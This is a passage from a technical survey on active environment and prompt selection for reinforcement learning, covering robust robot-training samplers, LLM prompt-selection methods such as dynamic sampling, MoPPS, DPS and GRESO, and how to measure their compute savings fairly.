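| CeSoR | Known D₀ and a suitable family | CVaR over D₀, corrected with clipped weights | Rare, costly failures |
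| RoML | Known D₀ and a suitable family | Average over D, which approximates the worst-ε subset | Adaptive policies, existing training code |
| Automatic domain randomization | A starting environment and a measure of success | Widest ranges the policy can handle | Unknown ranges |
| PLR | Levels that the simulator can recreate | High-scoring stored levels, uncorrected | Procedurally generated levels |
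| SAMPLR | Known D₀ and a simulator that can restart from any state | Average over D₀, corrected step by step | Hidden parameters, fast simulators |

An uncorrected method can be appropriate when the builder cares about the worst environments and wants the policy to give them more weight than D₀ does. The risk is that nobody has specified how much more, so it is worth measuring both average and tail performance on environments drawn from D₀.

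Newer methods mostly make D more flexible. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (Curtis, Li et al., 2025) represents D with a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns simple random numbers into samples from a complicated distribution. A flow can represent separate groups of environments, such as light and heavy robots, and it gives the probability density that importance weights require. The training objective combines high reward with a bonus for variety, so D spreads out over environments that the policy can handle, much as in automatic domain randomization, instead of concentrating on the hardest. The method was more robust than earlier ones with simpler distributions in six simulated tasks and one real one.

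Learning the distribution does not always outperform well-tuned uniform sampling. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested DORAEMON, which makes D as broad as possible while keeping the success rate above a minimum. Its performance was comparable to that of uniform sampling with hand-tuned limits. DORAEMON removed the need to tune those limits by hand, which is useful when each attempt requires a full training run.

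An adaptive distribution can also follow a misleading signal. *Real-World Deployment of Massively Parallel Sampling-Based MPC for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot that plans by simulating its actions in several versions of the physics and gives more weight to versions that match its observations. The weights drifted towards heavy objects and high friction, because objects that hardly move can appear to match by accident. Adapting the margin at which the simulator registers contact worked better, but on the real robot the advantage over equal weights was small and statistically inconclusive. The robot used the weights for planning rather than training, but a sampler that scores training environments by behaviour could have the same problem.

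Fixed ranges are also still used for demanding robots. The bicycle robot was trained with standard randomization, and its policies performed about equally well in simulation with or without it. This result is little evidence about transfer to a real trail, but it suggests a simple check. Before building a sampler, one can train one policy in the default environment and another with uniform sampling, then compare their worst returns over D₀. If neither policy has a weak region, an active sampler has little to improve in simulation.

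## Choosing prompts when training language models

The same problem arises when training language models with reinforcement learning. The model is the policy, a prompt such as a mathematics problem takes the place of an environment, and each answer is a trajectory. A program checks the answer and usually gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, so the expected return on a prompt is the model's success rate s.

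Answers to hard problems can be thousands of words long, and generating them takes most of the training time. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Act Only When It Pays*, timed one training run of a 7-billion-parameter model, and generation took 156 of its 178 hours. Not generating answers that are useless for training therefore saves a lot of computation.

### Prompts that teach nothing

The usual training algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It generates a group of G answers to each prompt and compares each answer with the rest of its group. If answer i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

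Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 8 are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

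The probability that a group has identical rewards is s^G + (1 − s)^G:

| Success rate s | Identical rewards, G = 8 | Identical rewards, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 17% | 2.8% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% |

With groups of eight, almost every group has mixed results, and is therefore useful, at a success rate of 0.5, while two out of three are useless at 0.95. Any prompt with a success rate between 0.3 and 0.7 gives mixed results at least 94% of the time, so a sampler doesn't have to predict success rates very precisely.

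### Why the hardest prompts are the wrong target

A robot's return can vary even in an environment where it does badly, for example because it sometimes walks further before falling. When a language model's rewards are 0 or 1, the hardest prompts are those it never solves, so a sampler that selected prompts with the lowest returns would fill its batches with groups of zeros. The goal also differs, since someone training a language model usually wants higher average accuracy on new problems and doesn't need a guarantee for the hardest training prompts.

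Prompt samplers are therefore designed to select prompts of medium difficulty, where the learnability score s(1 − s) is also highest. Wen and colleagues cover both robots and prompts with one rule, which selects the candidates whose predicted outcome is closest to a target. The target is the highest predicted difficulty in the pool for robots and a success rate of about 0.5 for prompts.

Experiments support training on prompts of intermediate difficulty. *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested several models and datasets and found that prompts with a success rate of roughly 50% were the most sample-efficient. The benefit doesn't depend entirely on GRPO's comparison of answers within a group. In *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), selecting prompts of intermediate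 difficulty raised accuracy on a hard number puzzle from 32.7% to 40.1% using PPO with only one answer per prompt.

### Dynamic sampling

The passive method is dynamic sampling, which researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced in *DAPO* (2025), a description of their training system. It works much like EPOpt's filter:

1. Draw random prompts and generate a group of answers to each (16 per prompt in DAPO).
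2. Drop every prompt whose answers are all correct or all wrong.
3. Repeat until there are enough prompts for a full batch (512 in DAPO), then update the model.

Unlike EPOpt's batch, a batch built by dynamic sampling always has the same number of useful prompts, but the number of answers needed to fill it varies. DAPO combined dynamic sampling with four other changes to GRPO. Dynamic sampling was added last and raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of the five changes.

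If a fraction f of prompts gives mixed results, dynamic sampling generates about 1/f times as many answers as it uses. Zheng and colleagues found that f fell to about 20% late in training because the model had learned to solve many of the prompts every time. At that point, dynamic sampling discards about four out of five answers it generates.

The DAPO team argued that the extra answers generated in dynamic sampling need not slow training much. In a system that waits for every answer before updating, a few very long answers cause most of the delay, so generating more answers alongside them adds little time. But Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models*, later found that dynamic sampling generated four times as many answers as uniform sampling. Training took 3.3 times as long for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and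 2.4 times as long for one with 7 billion.

Dynamic sampling also tends to discard hard prompts that the model can occasionally solve, as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out. If the model solves a prompt 2% of the time, a group of 8 answers has a 15% chance of containing a correct one, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance. *Reinforce-Ada* therefore generates more answers for harder prompts instead of dropping them.

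A compromise is to test each prompt with a few answers first. *SPEED-RL* (2025) generates 4 to 8 answers and completes the group only if the prompt looks suitable. With groups of 16 and a test of 4, a rejected prompt takes a quarter of the usual computation. But short tests are unreliable. If the sampler rejects any prompt with four identical results, it will reject a prompt with a success rate of 0.8 about 41% of the time.

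### Estimating each prompt's success rate

Predictive methods choose prompts before generating any answers. One way to do this is to sort the prompts once, from easy to hard, before training. Such fixed schedules have had mixed results. In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026), an easy-to-hard order did better than random order on Sudoku (accuracy of 0.205 compared with 0.164) but worse on programming problems (0.580 compared with 0.607). A fixed order also doesn't adjust to how quickly the model is improving.

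Qu and colleagues proposed Model Predictive Prompt Selection (MoPPS), which adapts MPTS to prompts and updates its estimates during training. Because prompts have no vector of environment parameters to predict from, MoPPS keeps a separate estimate for each prompt.

The estimate is a Beta distribution, a curve over possible success rates with two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). Both start at 1, which makes all success rates equally likely. After the model gives c correct answers out of G, MoPPS sets

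a ← λa + (1 − λ) + c

b ← λb + (1 − λ) + (G − c)

The discount λ, which is between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of old results. With λ = 0.5, a new prompt with 6 correct answers out of 8 gets a = 7 and b = 3, for a mean of 0.70. If the model later solves it 8 times out of 8, a becomes 12, b becomes 2, and the mean rises to 0.86.

MoPPS chooses a batch by Thompson sampling. It draws one success rate from each candidate prompt's distribution and keeps the prompts whose draws are closest to 0.5. The predicted and actual success rates had a rank correlation above 0.5 across tasks and models.

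Qu and colleagues also tested every prompt before training to get better starting estimates. This took 60,000 additional answers and left the final average accuracy about the same (51.7% compared with 51.8%). When they never updated those starting estimates, accuracy declined later in training.

A weakness of MoPPS is that it updates a prompt's estimate only when it selects that prompt. After eight wrong answers, a new prompt has a = 1 and b = 9, and a draw from that distribution exceeds 0.3 only 4% of the time. The model may become able to solve the prompt long before MoPPS selects it again. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) replaces the discount with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that changes over time. Its predictions had much smaller errors than MoPPS's, and its selection rule returns to prompts that have not been selected for a long time.

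### Tracking changes between solved and unsolved

Mao and colleagues developed Dynamics-Predictive Sampling (DPS), which directly predicts whether a prompt will give mixed results. DPS puts each prompt in one of three states: fully unsolved, partly solved or fully solved. It also estimates, for each prompt, the probability of moving from one state to another between training steps. This is a hidden Markov model, "hidden" because the state is unknown whenever the language model doesn't attempt the prompt.

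Suppose a partly solved prompt has an 80% chance of staying partly solved at each step and a 20% chance of becoming fully solved, and a fully solved prompt has a 10% chance of becoming partly solved again. If a prompt is partly solved now, it has an 80% chance of being partly solved at the next step and a 66% chance at the step after that. DPS makes this calculation for every prompt and trains on those most likely to be partly solved.

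DPS discounts old evidence about every prompt at every step, including those it didn't select. Estimates for prompts that go unselected therefore drift towards equal probabilities, and DPS eventually selects them again. On many tasks, about 90% of the prompts in its batches gave mixed results. Its advantage over uniform sampling was largest with groups of four, where random prompts are most likely to give identical rewards.

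MoPPS and DPS come from overlapping teams, who report the same baseline results, so one table can compare them. The models trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, and accuracy is the average over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Answers | Hours | Accuracy, 7B model | Answers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 48.6% | 737,000 | 27 | 59.3% | 287,000 | 30 |
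| Dynamic sampling | 52.0% | 2,933,000 | 89 | 62.4% | 1,147,000 | 73 |
| MoPPS | 51.8% | 737,000 | – | 62.2% | 287,000 | – |
| DPS | 52.1% | 737,000 | 32 | 63.1% | 287,000 | 39 |

Both predictive methods match dynamic sampling's accuracy with a quarter as many answers, and DPS takes roughly half the time or less. The three methods' accuracies differ by less than one percentage point and are given without standard errors, so it is unclear which method is most accurate.

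The predictive methods generate as many answers per step as uniform sampling, but they improve accuracy or reach the same accuracy sooner. MoPPS reached the same accuracy up to 1.8 times as fast. DPS took longer than uniform sampling, mainly because the better models it trained wrote longer answers.

However, the uniform baseline on MATH may be unusually weak. Its accuracy fell during training, probably because the model's answers became too similar. DAPO has a separate fix for this, and a builder should apply it to the baseline before crediting the whole gain to prompt selection.

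### Skipping prompts that keep giving identical rewards

Zheng and colleagues' GRESO is simpler because it doesn't estimate success rates. It relies on their finding that useless prompts, those whose responses all get the same reward, tend to stay useless. Over 90% of the prompts that were useless in one pass through the data had also been useless in an earlier pass. But about 20% of the prompts that were once useless later gave mixed rewards, so removing them permanently would be a mistake.

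GRESO therefore skips a prompt with probability 1 − xᶻ, where z is the number of times in a row that the prompt has given identical rewards and x is an exploration rate. With x = 0.5, it skips a prompt half the time after one such result and 87.5% of the time after three. GRESO uses separate exploration rates for prompts that the model always solves and prompts that it always fails. It adjusts each rate by one percentage point per iteration, aiming for batches of answers in which 8.3% of prompts are too easy and 16.7% are too hard. The target is higher for hard prompts because the model is expected to learn to solve some of them.

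After generating answers, GRESO still drops any prompt whose answers all receive the same reward, and it draws more prompts until the batch is full. It is essentially dynamic sampling with fewer wasted attempts. In six comparisons, dynamic sampling needed 1.5 to 3.35 times as many answers as GRESO, and the two methods' average accuracies were within 0.6 percentage points of each other.

Those counts stop at each run's most accurate checkpoint, so they partly depend on when that checkpoint occurred. The running times are a cleaner comparison because they cover 1,000 training steps for both methods. GRESO cut the total time from 178.0 to 88.3 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model, and by a little under 30% for two smaller models.

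### Predicting from the prompt itself

MoPPS, DPS and GRESO all need earlier results on the same prompt. This works well when the model trains on each prompt many times, but with a large dataset it may train on some prompts only once or twice. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) criticizes MoPPS for this and uses a small model that shares information between prompts.

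Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL), from Gao and colleagues, also shares information between prompts. It trains a value network alongside the policy to predict the policy's success rate on each prompt, then selects prompts with predictions near 0.5. If the policy has recently learned to solve one kind of equation, the network can predict that similar equations have become easier, even if the policy has never attempted them.

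When training on MATH, PCL identified prompts of medium difficulty 12.1 times faster than methods that generate answers before choosing prompts. On DeepScaleR, a larger set of mathematics problems, it was 16.9 times faster. These figures cover only the search for prompts, and the model still has to generate answers to the ones selected. If the search took half of the training time, making it 12.1 times faster would shorten training by 46%.

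### A direct comparison on Countdown

In October 2026, Wen and colleagues compared several of these methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 8 make 29, because 3 × 7 + 8 = 29. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, for 100 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt. The table gives accuracy on new puzzles:

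| Method | Four numbers | Three or four numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.3% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Uniform sampling | 51.1% | 73.8% | 62.5% |
| PCL | 51.0% | 72.8% | 61.9% |
| MoPPS | 52.9% | 73.9% | 63.4% |
| GRESO | 53.8% | 73.8% | 63.8% |
| Look-ahead predictor (ICRPM) | 55.7% | 75.1% | 65.4% |

Training on uniformly sampled prompts raised the average by 60 percentage points. The best sampler, which predicts difficulty one update ahead, added another 2.9. MoPPS and GRESO each scored about one point above uniform sampling, and PCL scored slightly below it. The results have no standard errors, so any of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

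GRESO also took 17.8 hours, compared with about 11.1 for the other methods. Uniform sampling could have run for about 160 steps in 17.8 hours, which might have closed a gap of 1.3 points.

The short training run probably put methods that keep a separate record for each prompt at a disadvantage. The run allowed only 12,800 attempts at prompts (100 × 128), but the dataset contained 20,000 prompts, so MoPPS and GRESO had little or no history for most of them. The look-ahead predictor shares information between prompts, which may explain part of its lead. But PCL also shares information, so sharing can't explain the whole lead.

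Mao and colleagues found much larger gains on Countdown, where DPS raised accuracy on the four-number puzzles from 39.4% to 47.8%. Their run was longer, with 246,000 answers instead of about 102,000, which gave DPS more history, but they also used a different model and different training settings.

Rewarding format can also interfere with prompt selection. In the comparison by Wen and colleagues, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. If all eight answers are wrong but two have the right format, GRPO divides by a very small standard deviation and gives those two an advantage of 1.73, the same as two correct answers would get among six failures. A filter that only checks whether rewards differ will keep this prompt, although it teaches the model nothing about arithmetic. Wen and colleagues avoid this by predicting how often the model gets the puzzle fully right.

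### Software agents

Prompt selection could save even more compute when training software agents, because each trajectory involves reading a code repository, editing files and running tests, often over many steps. The tests determine the reward, so when every attempt at a task gets the same test results, GRPO again gets no learning signal from it.

*TreeFlex* (2026) started with 500 training tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of repository problems, and kept only those on which some earlier attempts had succeeded and others had failed. This left 217 tasks for one type of agent and 191 for another. Each agent would have learned nothing from more than half of the original tasks, at least at the time of those attempts. The selection also depended on the agent, since 33 of the second agent's 191 tasks never gave mixed results for the first.

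Like GRESO, this filter uses past results to avoid useless attempts, but it selects the tasks only once. In GRESO's mathematics experiments, about a fifth of the useless prompts later became useful. If software tasks behave similarly, it would make sense to retry some of the excluded tasks as the agent improves.

New tasks have no past results, so a sampler needs another source for its first estimates of their difficulty. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) trains a predictor on task descriptions and other information available before an attempt. Its data cover 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, in software engineering and other areas, and 497 combinations of models and agent software. Such predictions could replace MoPPS's uniform starting estimates, but the sampler would still have to update them for the agent being trained.

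A software task on which every attempt fails may also be faulty. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes checking that each task's tests failed before the reference code change and passed after it. It notes that a task can pass this check and still be poor training data, for example when the prompt omits a detail that the tests require. The agent then fails for a reason that more practice can't fix. GRESO would still retry such a task occasionally, and a method that samples more answers for hard prompts would attempt it even more often, so a builder should inspect tasks that are never solved before raising their exploration rate.

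## Measuring the saving against passive sampling

Dynamic sampling for prompts and EPOpt's filter for robots both waste computation by running many trajectories and training on a few. The same formula gives the share of those runs that an active sampler avoids in each case.

Suppose each update needs N_C trajectories from the worst-ε subset. A passive filter keeps a fraction ε of the trajectories it runs, so it has to run N_C/ε. An active sampler runs N_B probes and then N_C training trajectories. If it finds the right environments, it saves

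1 − (N_B + N_C)/(N_C/ε) = 1 − ε(1 + N_B/N_C)

The saving is zero when N_B = N_C(1 − ε)/ε, which is the number of trajectories that the filter discards. With 24 probes and 24 training trajectories, the formula gives:

| ε | Passive runs | Active runs | Saving | Break-even number of probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 240 | 48 | 80% | 216 |
| 0.25 | 96 | 48 | 50% | 72 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 48 | 0% | 24 |

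Narayanaswami and colleagues used the first row to motivate EffAcTS. Their largest setting saved 75% because it had 30 of each instead of 24.

A sampler that learns from training runs, such as MPTS, needs no probes and so saves 1 − ε, where ε should be the fraction of candidates it selects. On the Meta-RL tasks, MPTS fills a batch of 20 from 30 candidates. A filter that kept the same fraction would run all 30 environments, so MPTS saves a third of the runs, rather than the 90% that ε = 0.1 would give.

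Prediction errors reduce the saving. If only half of the active batch belongs to the true worst 10%, each wanted trajectory takes twice as many runs, and the saving in the first row falls from 80% to 60%. The filter also misranks some environments because it judges each by a single noisy run, so a fair calculation includes the errors of both methods.

A warm-up would also reduce the saving. When Rajeswaran and colleagues compared values of ε, they discarded nothing for the first 100 of 200 iterations. If the active sampler needed the same warm-up, it would save 80% only in the second half, or 40% over the whole run.

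Uniform sampling that trains on every trajectory discards none, so an active sampler cannot save trajectories by avoiding discards. With N_B = N_C, the active sampler runs twice as many trajectories per update for a batch of the same size. It therefore uses fewer trajectories in total only if it reaches the same robustness in fewer than half as many updates.

### Two meanings of sample efficiency

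Papers use "sample efficiency" for two claims. One is that a sampler needs fewer trajectories to train an equally robust policy, as in the comparison of EffAcTS with EPOpt. The other is that it trains a more robust policy with the same number of trajectories, as in the comparison of MPTS with uniform sampling.

Suppose uniform sampling raises the tail return, the average return in the worst 10% of environments, to 2,500 after 30,000 trajectories and then stops improving. An active sampler reaches 2,500 after 10,000 trajectories and levels off at 2,750. It needs 67% fewer trajectories to match uniform sampling, and its tail return at 30,000 trajectories is 10% higher. If it levelled off at 2,500 instead, the 67% saving would remain but the 10% gain would disappear. A plot of tail return against total trajectories, including those used for probes, shows both the saving and the gain.

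Equal robustness is hard to establish with a few training runs. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 200 between runs, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 290 in each direction, so two methods that look comparable could differ by a few hundred. It is better to set the largest acceptable loss in advance, say 100, and accept the claim only if the whole interval lies above −100. If the methods are equally good, meeting this standard requires at least 30 runs per method.

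### Trajectories and simulator steps

Counting trajectories gives every run equal weight, even though a run that ends early takes less computation. Which runs end early depends on the task. Failed runs end early in Hopper, but in a navigation task that stops at the goal, they last until the time limit.

Suppose 24 of 240 random environments are hard, and the policy fails in all of them and succeeds everywhere else. The active sampler runs 20 of its 30 probes and all 30 of its training trajectories in hard environments. Short runs last 200 steps and long ones 1,000:

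| | Passive | Active | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories, either task | 240 | 60 | 75% |
| Steps, if failures are short | 220,800 | 20,000 | 91% |
| Steps, if failures are long | 67,200 | 52,000 | 23% |

Steps are the better unit for comparing samplers, but the saving in steps changes during training. As the policy learns to stay upright, it fails less often and its episodes get longer. Adding up the steps over the whole training run is therefore better than measuring one iteration.

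### Serial probes and parallel workers

Waiting time depends on how many runs can happen at once. EffAcTS has to run its probes one after another, but it can run its training trajectories in parallel. Rajeswaran and colleagues ran EPOpt on six processors. With six processors and runs of equal length, 240 passive runs take 40 rounds. EffAcTS takes 30 rounds for its probes and 5 for its 30 training runs, a total of 35, so it saves only 12.5% of the time despite running 75% fewer trajectories.

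| Workers | Passive rounds | Active rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 60 |
| 6 | 40 | 35 |
| 7 | 35 | 35 |
| 30 | 8 | 31 |
| 240 | 1 | 31 |

With more than seven workers, passive sampling is faster than active selection. Ignoring rounding, the two methods take the same time with (N_P − N_C)/N_B workers, where N_P is the number of passive runs. Here that is (240 − 30)/30 = 7.

Run length can change the crossover point substantially. If failures are short, as in the Hopper example, the passive method takes about 36,800 step-times with six workers and the active one takes 15,000, a saving of 59%. If failures are long, the passive method takes 11,200 and the active one 27,000, or 2.4 times as long.

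Running probes in groups shortens the iteration. With six workers, five groups of six probes take 5 rounds, so the whole iteration takes 10 rounds instead of 35. The bandit can then adjust to results only four times, but in the level-set experiments described earlier, choosing measurements in groups reduced accuracy only slightly. With 240 workers, an iteration with grouped probes would still take 6 rounds, compared with 1 for passive sampling. Methods without probes avoid this delay because they can run their whole batch at once.

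With 240 workers, the passive method finishes sooner but does four times as much simulation. The active method may still be cheaper if other jobs can use the workers it leaves idle, but not if the builder has rented all 240 for this job alone.

### The cost of the predictive model

Counting trajectories leaves out the time spent fitting a model and scoring candidates. With one worker, the active method in the example avoids 180 runs per iteration, so it saves time only if fitting and scoring take less time than 180 runs. That limit is three minutes if a run takes a second, but 0.18 seconds if a run takes a millisecond.

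The relative overhead therefore depends mostly on how much computation the rest of training takes. Wang and colleagues found that MPTS added 14% to the running time on their sine-wave problem, where each task takes little computation. In image classification with a large pretrained model, it added 1%.

### What GPU simulators change

A GPU simulator advances thousands of environments at once. According to the MuJoCo documentation, the GPU version, MuJoCo Warp, is designed to maximize total simulation steps per second, whereas the ordinary CPU version is designed to finish each step quickly. Passive sampling needs the high total throughput that the GPU version is built for, but serial probes need each step to finish quickly. *mjlab* (2026), a training framework that uses MuJoCo Warp, lets physical parameters differ between the environments in a batch, so a single batch can cover a broad sample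 of the source distribution.

Speeds vary enormously between tasks. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *LocoMuJoCo*, timed a humanoid robot. *SmallSatSim* (2026) simulates free-flying spacecraft, and *FALCON-S* (2026) simulates fixed-wing aircraft. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026) includes both a simple pole-balancing task and soft materials for surgical robots, and *Space Robotics Bench* (2025) includes excavation with simulated grains of soil. Their results on a single GPU were:

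| Task | Environments at once | Total steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 1 | 402 |
| Humanoid | 1,024 | 185,070 |
| Humanoid | 8,192 | 377,642 |
| Spacecraft without contacts | 1 | 4,500 |
| Spacecraft without contacts | 4,096 | 10.9 million |
| Aircraft | 16,384 | 19.5 million |
| Pole balancing | 8,192 | 2.03 million |
| Pushing a soft body | About 512 | 8,860 |
| Excavation | Any number | About 40 |

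For the humanoid, one run of 1,000 steps takes about 2.5 seconds on the GPU, while 1,024 runs in parallel take 5.5 seconds. Thirty serial probes therefore take 75 seconds. Moving them to the CPU, which runs 1,126 steps per second with one process, reduces this to 27 seconds, still about five times as long as simulating 1,024 random environments. Over 150 iterations, simulation for the passive method would take at most 14 minutes, even with 1,024 runs per iteration instead of 240. The serial probes alone would take 67 minutes on the CPU or about three hours on the GPU. These times exclude the policy network and the learning update.

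The spacecraft figures show even more clearly how little time extra runs can add. A batch of 4,096 simulations takes only 1.7 times as long as a single run.

Discarded runs add time again once the GPU is fully occupied. For the humanoid, increasing the batch from 1,024 to 8,192 environments only doubles the total speed, so 8,192 runs take about 22 seconds, about four times as long as 1,024. Compared with a filter that simulates all 8,192 to find the worst 1,024, a sampler that could predict those 1,024 without probes would cut simulation time by about 75%. Large-scale training can therefore still benefit from active selection, but not from serial probing.

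Excavation, by contrast, runs at 40 steps per second in total regardless of the number of environments, so 240 runs of 1,000 steps take 100 minutes and 60 runs take 25. Running environments in parallel saves no time, so even probes run one at a time give the full 75% saving. Soft materials fall in between. Once the GPU is fully occupied, each additional 1,000-step run of soft-body pushing takes about 0.11 seconds, compared with 0.0005 seconds for pole balancing.

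Cameras can also slow down a fast simulator. *Isaac Lab* (2025) reports over 1.6 million steps per second, including learning time, for a robot arm opening a drawer, using eight GPUs and 16,384 environments. Tasks that required visual or terrain sensing ran more slowly. One GPU ran out of memory when simulating more than 48 cameras of the most realistic type.

A fast CPU simulator reduces the value of active selection too. In *UniLab* (2026), training with batched CPU simulation took about 109 minutes on one task, compared with 111 to 121 minutes for a GPU simulator. But in *FALCON-S*, a 16-core CPU reached its limit at about 10,000 steps per second, nearly 2,000 times slower than the GPU version. Moving a simulator like that to a GPU would save far more than any sampler could.

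### When simulation is not the bottleneck

Cutting simulation shortens training less when most of the training time goes into updating the policy. In *FlashNav* (2026), which trains robot navigation policies, increasing the number of environments from 64 to 1,024 made the simulator 3.9 to 8.2 times as fast, but made training only 1.69 times as fast for the one robot with training measurements. With 1,024 environments, training processed steps at 31% of the speed of the simulator alone. If simulation and learning take turns, simulation therefore takes about 31% of the training time. Removing three quarters of the simulation would then shorten training by about 24%, compared with 54% with 64 environments.

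Fast simulators also make it harder to count trajectories. Many training programs update the policy after a short piece of each run, before the run ends. *GGraph* (2026) collected 16,384 steps per update and varied how many environments shared them. With 2,048 environments, each contributed only 8 steps per update, and early learning slowed. A sampler that ranks environments by return can't use such pieces directly, because there is no return until the run ends. Selecting environments by return may therefore require longer rollouts than training would otherwise use, and the comparison should count them.

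Published simulator speeds are only a rough guide. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that some papers count physics alone, while others include rewards or the learning update. Of 47 papers on methods that used GPU simulators, 19 didn't give the number of environments. Speeds also vary widely between simulators on the same machine. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran the same robot arm in six simulators, each at its largest possible batch, and measured between 135,000 and 11.1 million physics steps per second. A builder should time the actual task with 1, 100 and 1,000 environments before deciding whether to write a sampler.

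### Choosing the baselines

A fair test reruns every baseline with the same policy network, learning algorithm and simulator. For a sampler with 30 probes and 30 training runs, a useful set of methods would be:

| Method | Runs simulated | Runs used for training | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active sampler | 60 | 30 | – |
| Uniform sampling | 60 | 60 | Whether selection is better than more varied data |
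| Discard after running, same budget | 60 | 6 | Whether prediction is better than filtering |
| Discard after running, full size | 240 | 24 | Whether the active sampler matches the filter with fewer runs |
| Random probes, same model | 60 | 30 | Whether choosing the probes actively matters |

The last comparison is easy to forget. A polynomial fitted to 30 random probes might find the worst environments almost as well as one fitted to the bandit's choices. Random probes can also run in parallel, so they would be preferable even if the fit were slightly less accurate.

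Methods with equal training batches can have different simulation budgets. In the MPTS experiments, exhaustive selection used twice as many simulator runs as the other methods. It did best on only one task, and might not have done so with half as many iterations.

Each method should also get the same amount of tuning. An active sampler adds settings, such as the number of probes, the size of the candidate pool and the bonus for uncertainty. If the builder tries 20 combinations for the active sampler but uses default settings for uniform sampling, the comparison favours the active sampler. If a new task requires new settings, the trial runs also count towards the resources the active sampler uses.

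### Measuring robustness

All methods should share the same test environments, drawn from the source distribution. Testing on environments that the active sampler selected would bias the estimate of its average performance. It is best to use one set of environments for choosing settings and deciding when to stop, and a separate set for the final result.

The final result should include the average and CVaR at several values of ε. Wang and colleagues report the worst 10%, 30% and 50%. A single value would not show that a policy does better in the worst 10% of environments but worse in the next 20%, which may happen. Small values of ε require many test environments, since the worst 5% of 100 environments is only five.

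Noise can make CVaR look worse than it is. Suppose a policy has an expected return of 3,000 in every test environment, and single runs have a standard deviation of 500. If the builder runs each environment once and averages the lowest 10% of the results, the estimate is about 2,120. With 25 runs per environment it is about 2,820, still below the true value. Rerunning the environments that did worst, as Rutherford and colleagues did, removes this bias. Without that step, a policy with more variable returns can appear less robust even if its expected returns are equally good.

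### How many training runs are enough

Reinforcement learning can give very different results when only the random seed changes, so the number of independent training runs matters more than the number of test episodes. Ten thousand test episodes with five separately trained policies still give only five independent results about the training method.

With five training runs per method, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about twice the standard deviation between runs. With ten runs, the difference has to be about 1.3 standard deviations. Most of the experiments on active selection in robot control used five to ten runs, so they could easily miss moderate improvements or losses.

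Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend reporting intervals instead of single averages when there are few runs. They compute the interval with a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the runs within each task, recomputes the overall score, and uses the spread of those scores as the interval. They also recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, because one extreme run affects it less than it affects the ordinary mean.

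The interquartile mean is not enough on its own to evaluate robust policies. If one training run in five produces a robot that falls over, the interquartile mean may give that run no weight, even though it matters to a builder who can train only once. Plotting every run's CVaR would make the failure visible.

Using the same seeds for both methods doesn't guarantee identical conditions on a GPU. Zhang and colleagues simulated a steel ball rolling into a stack of cubes, with fixed seeds and no deliberate randomness. In MuJoCo Warp, MuJoCo Playground and Madrona, the final positions of the cubes differed between repeated runs. In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, repeated runs matched, but parallel copies of the same environment within a run did not. Only Genesis and MJX gave identical results both between runs and between parallel copies. They attribute the differences mainly to tiny rounding errors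 that grow through repeated contacts. A difference between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that one method is better, even with matching seeds.

### Checking which environments the sampler chose

The test should also check the sampler's choices directly, as the accuracy check in EffAcTS does. At a few points during training, the builder can freeze the policy and measure its average return in each environment from a large random set.

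The frozen policy should be the one that trains on the selected batch, because rankings can change after a single update, as Wen and colleagues showed.

The share of the batch that belongs to the true worst 10% is easier to interpret than the percentile of the easiest environment, which Narayanaswami and colleagues reported. The gap between the batch's true average return and the true CVaR is also useful, because a small gap means that any wrong choices were nearly as hard as the right ones.

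These results help explain the final scores. If the batch was no harder than a random one but the policy still beat uniform sampling, the improvement came from something else, such as a different batch size. If the batch was hard but the worst returns did not improve, the environments may have been impossible, or the policy may have had too few successful runs to learn from.

The check needs many runs, so its compute should be reported separately from training. With 20 runs in each of 200 environments, it takes 4,000 runs. At the humanoid simulation's speed on a GPU, that is about 12 seconds for runs of 1,000 steps. In the excavation simulator, it would take 28 hours. A builder with a slow simulator can therefore test the sampler on a fast, simplified version of the task first, then run a smaller check on the real task.
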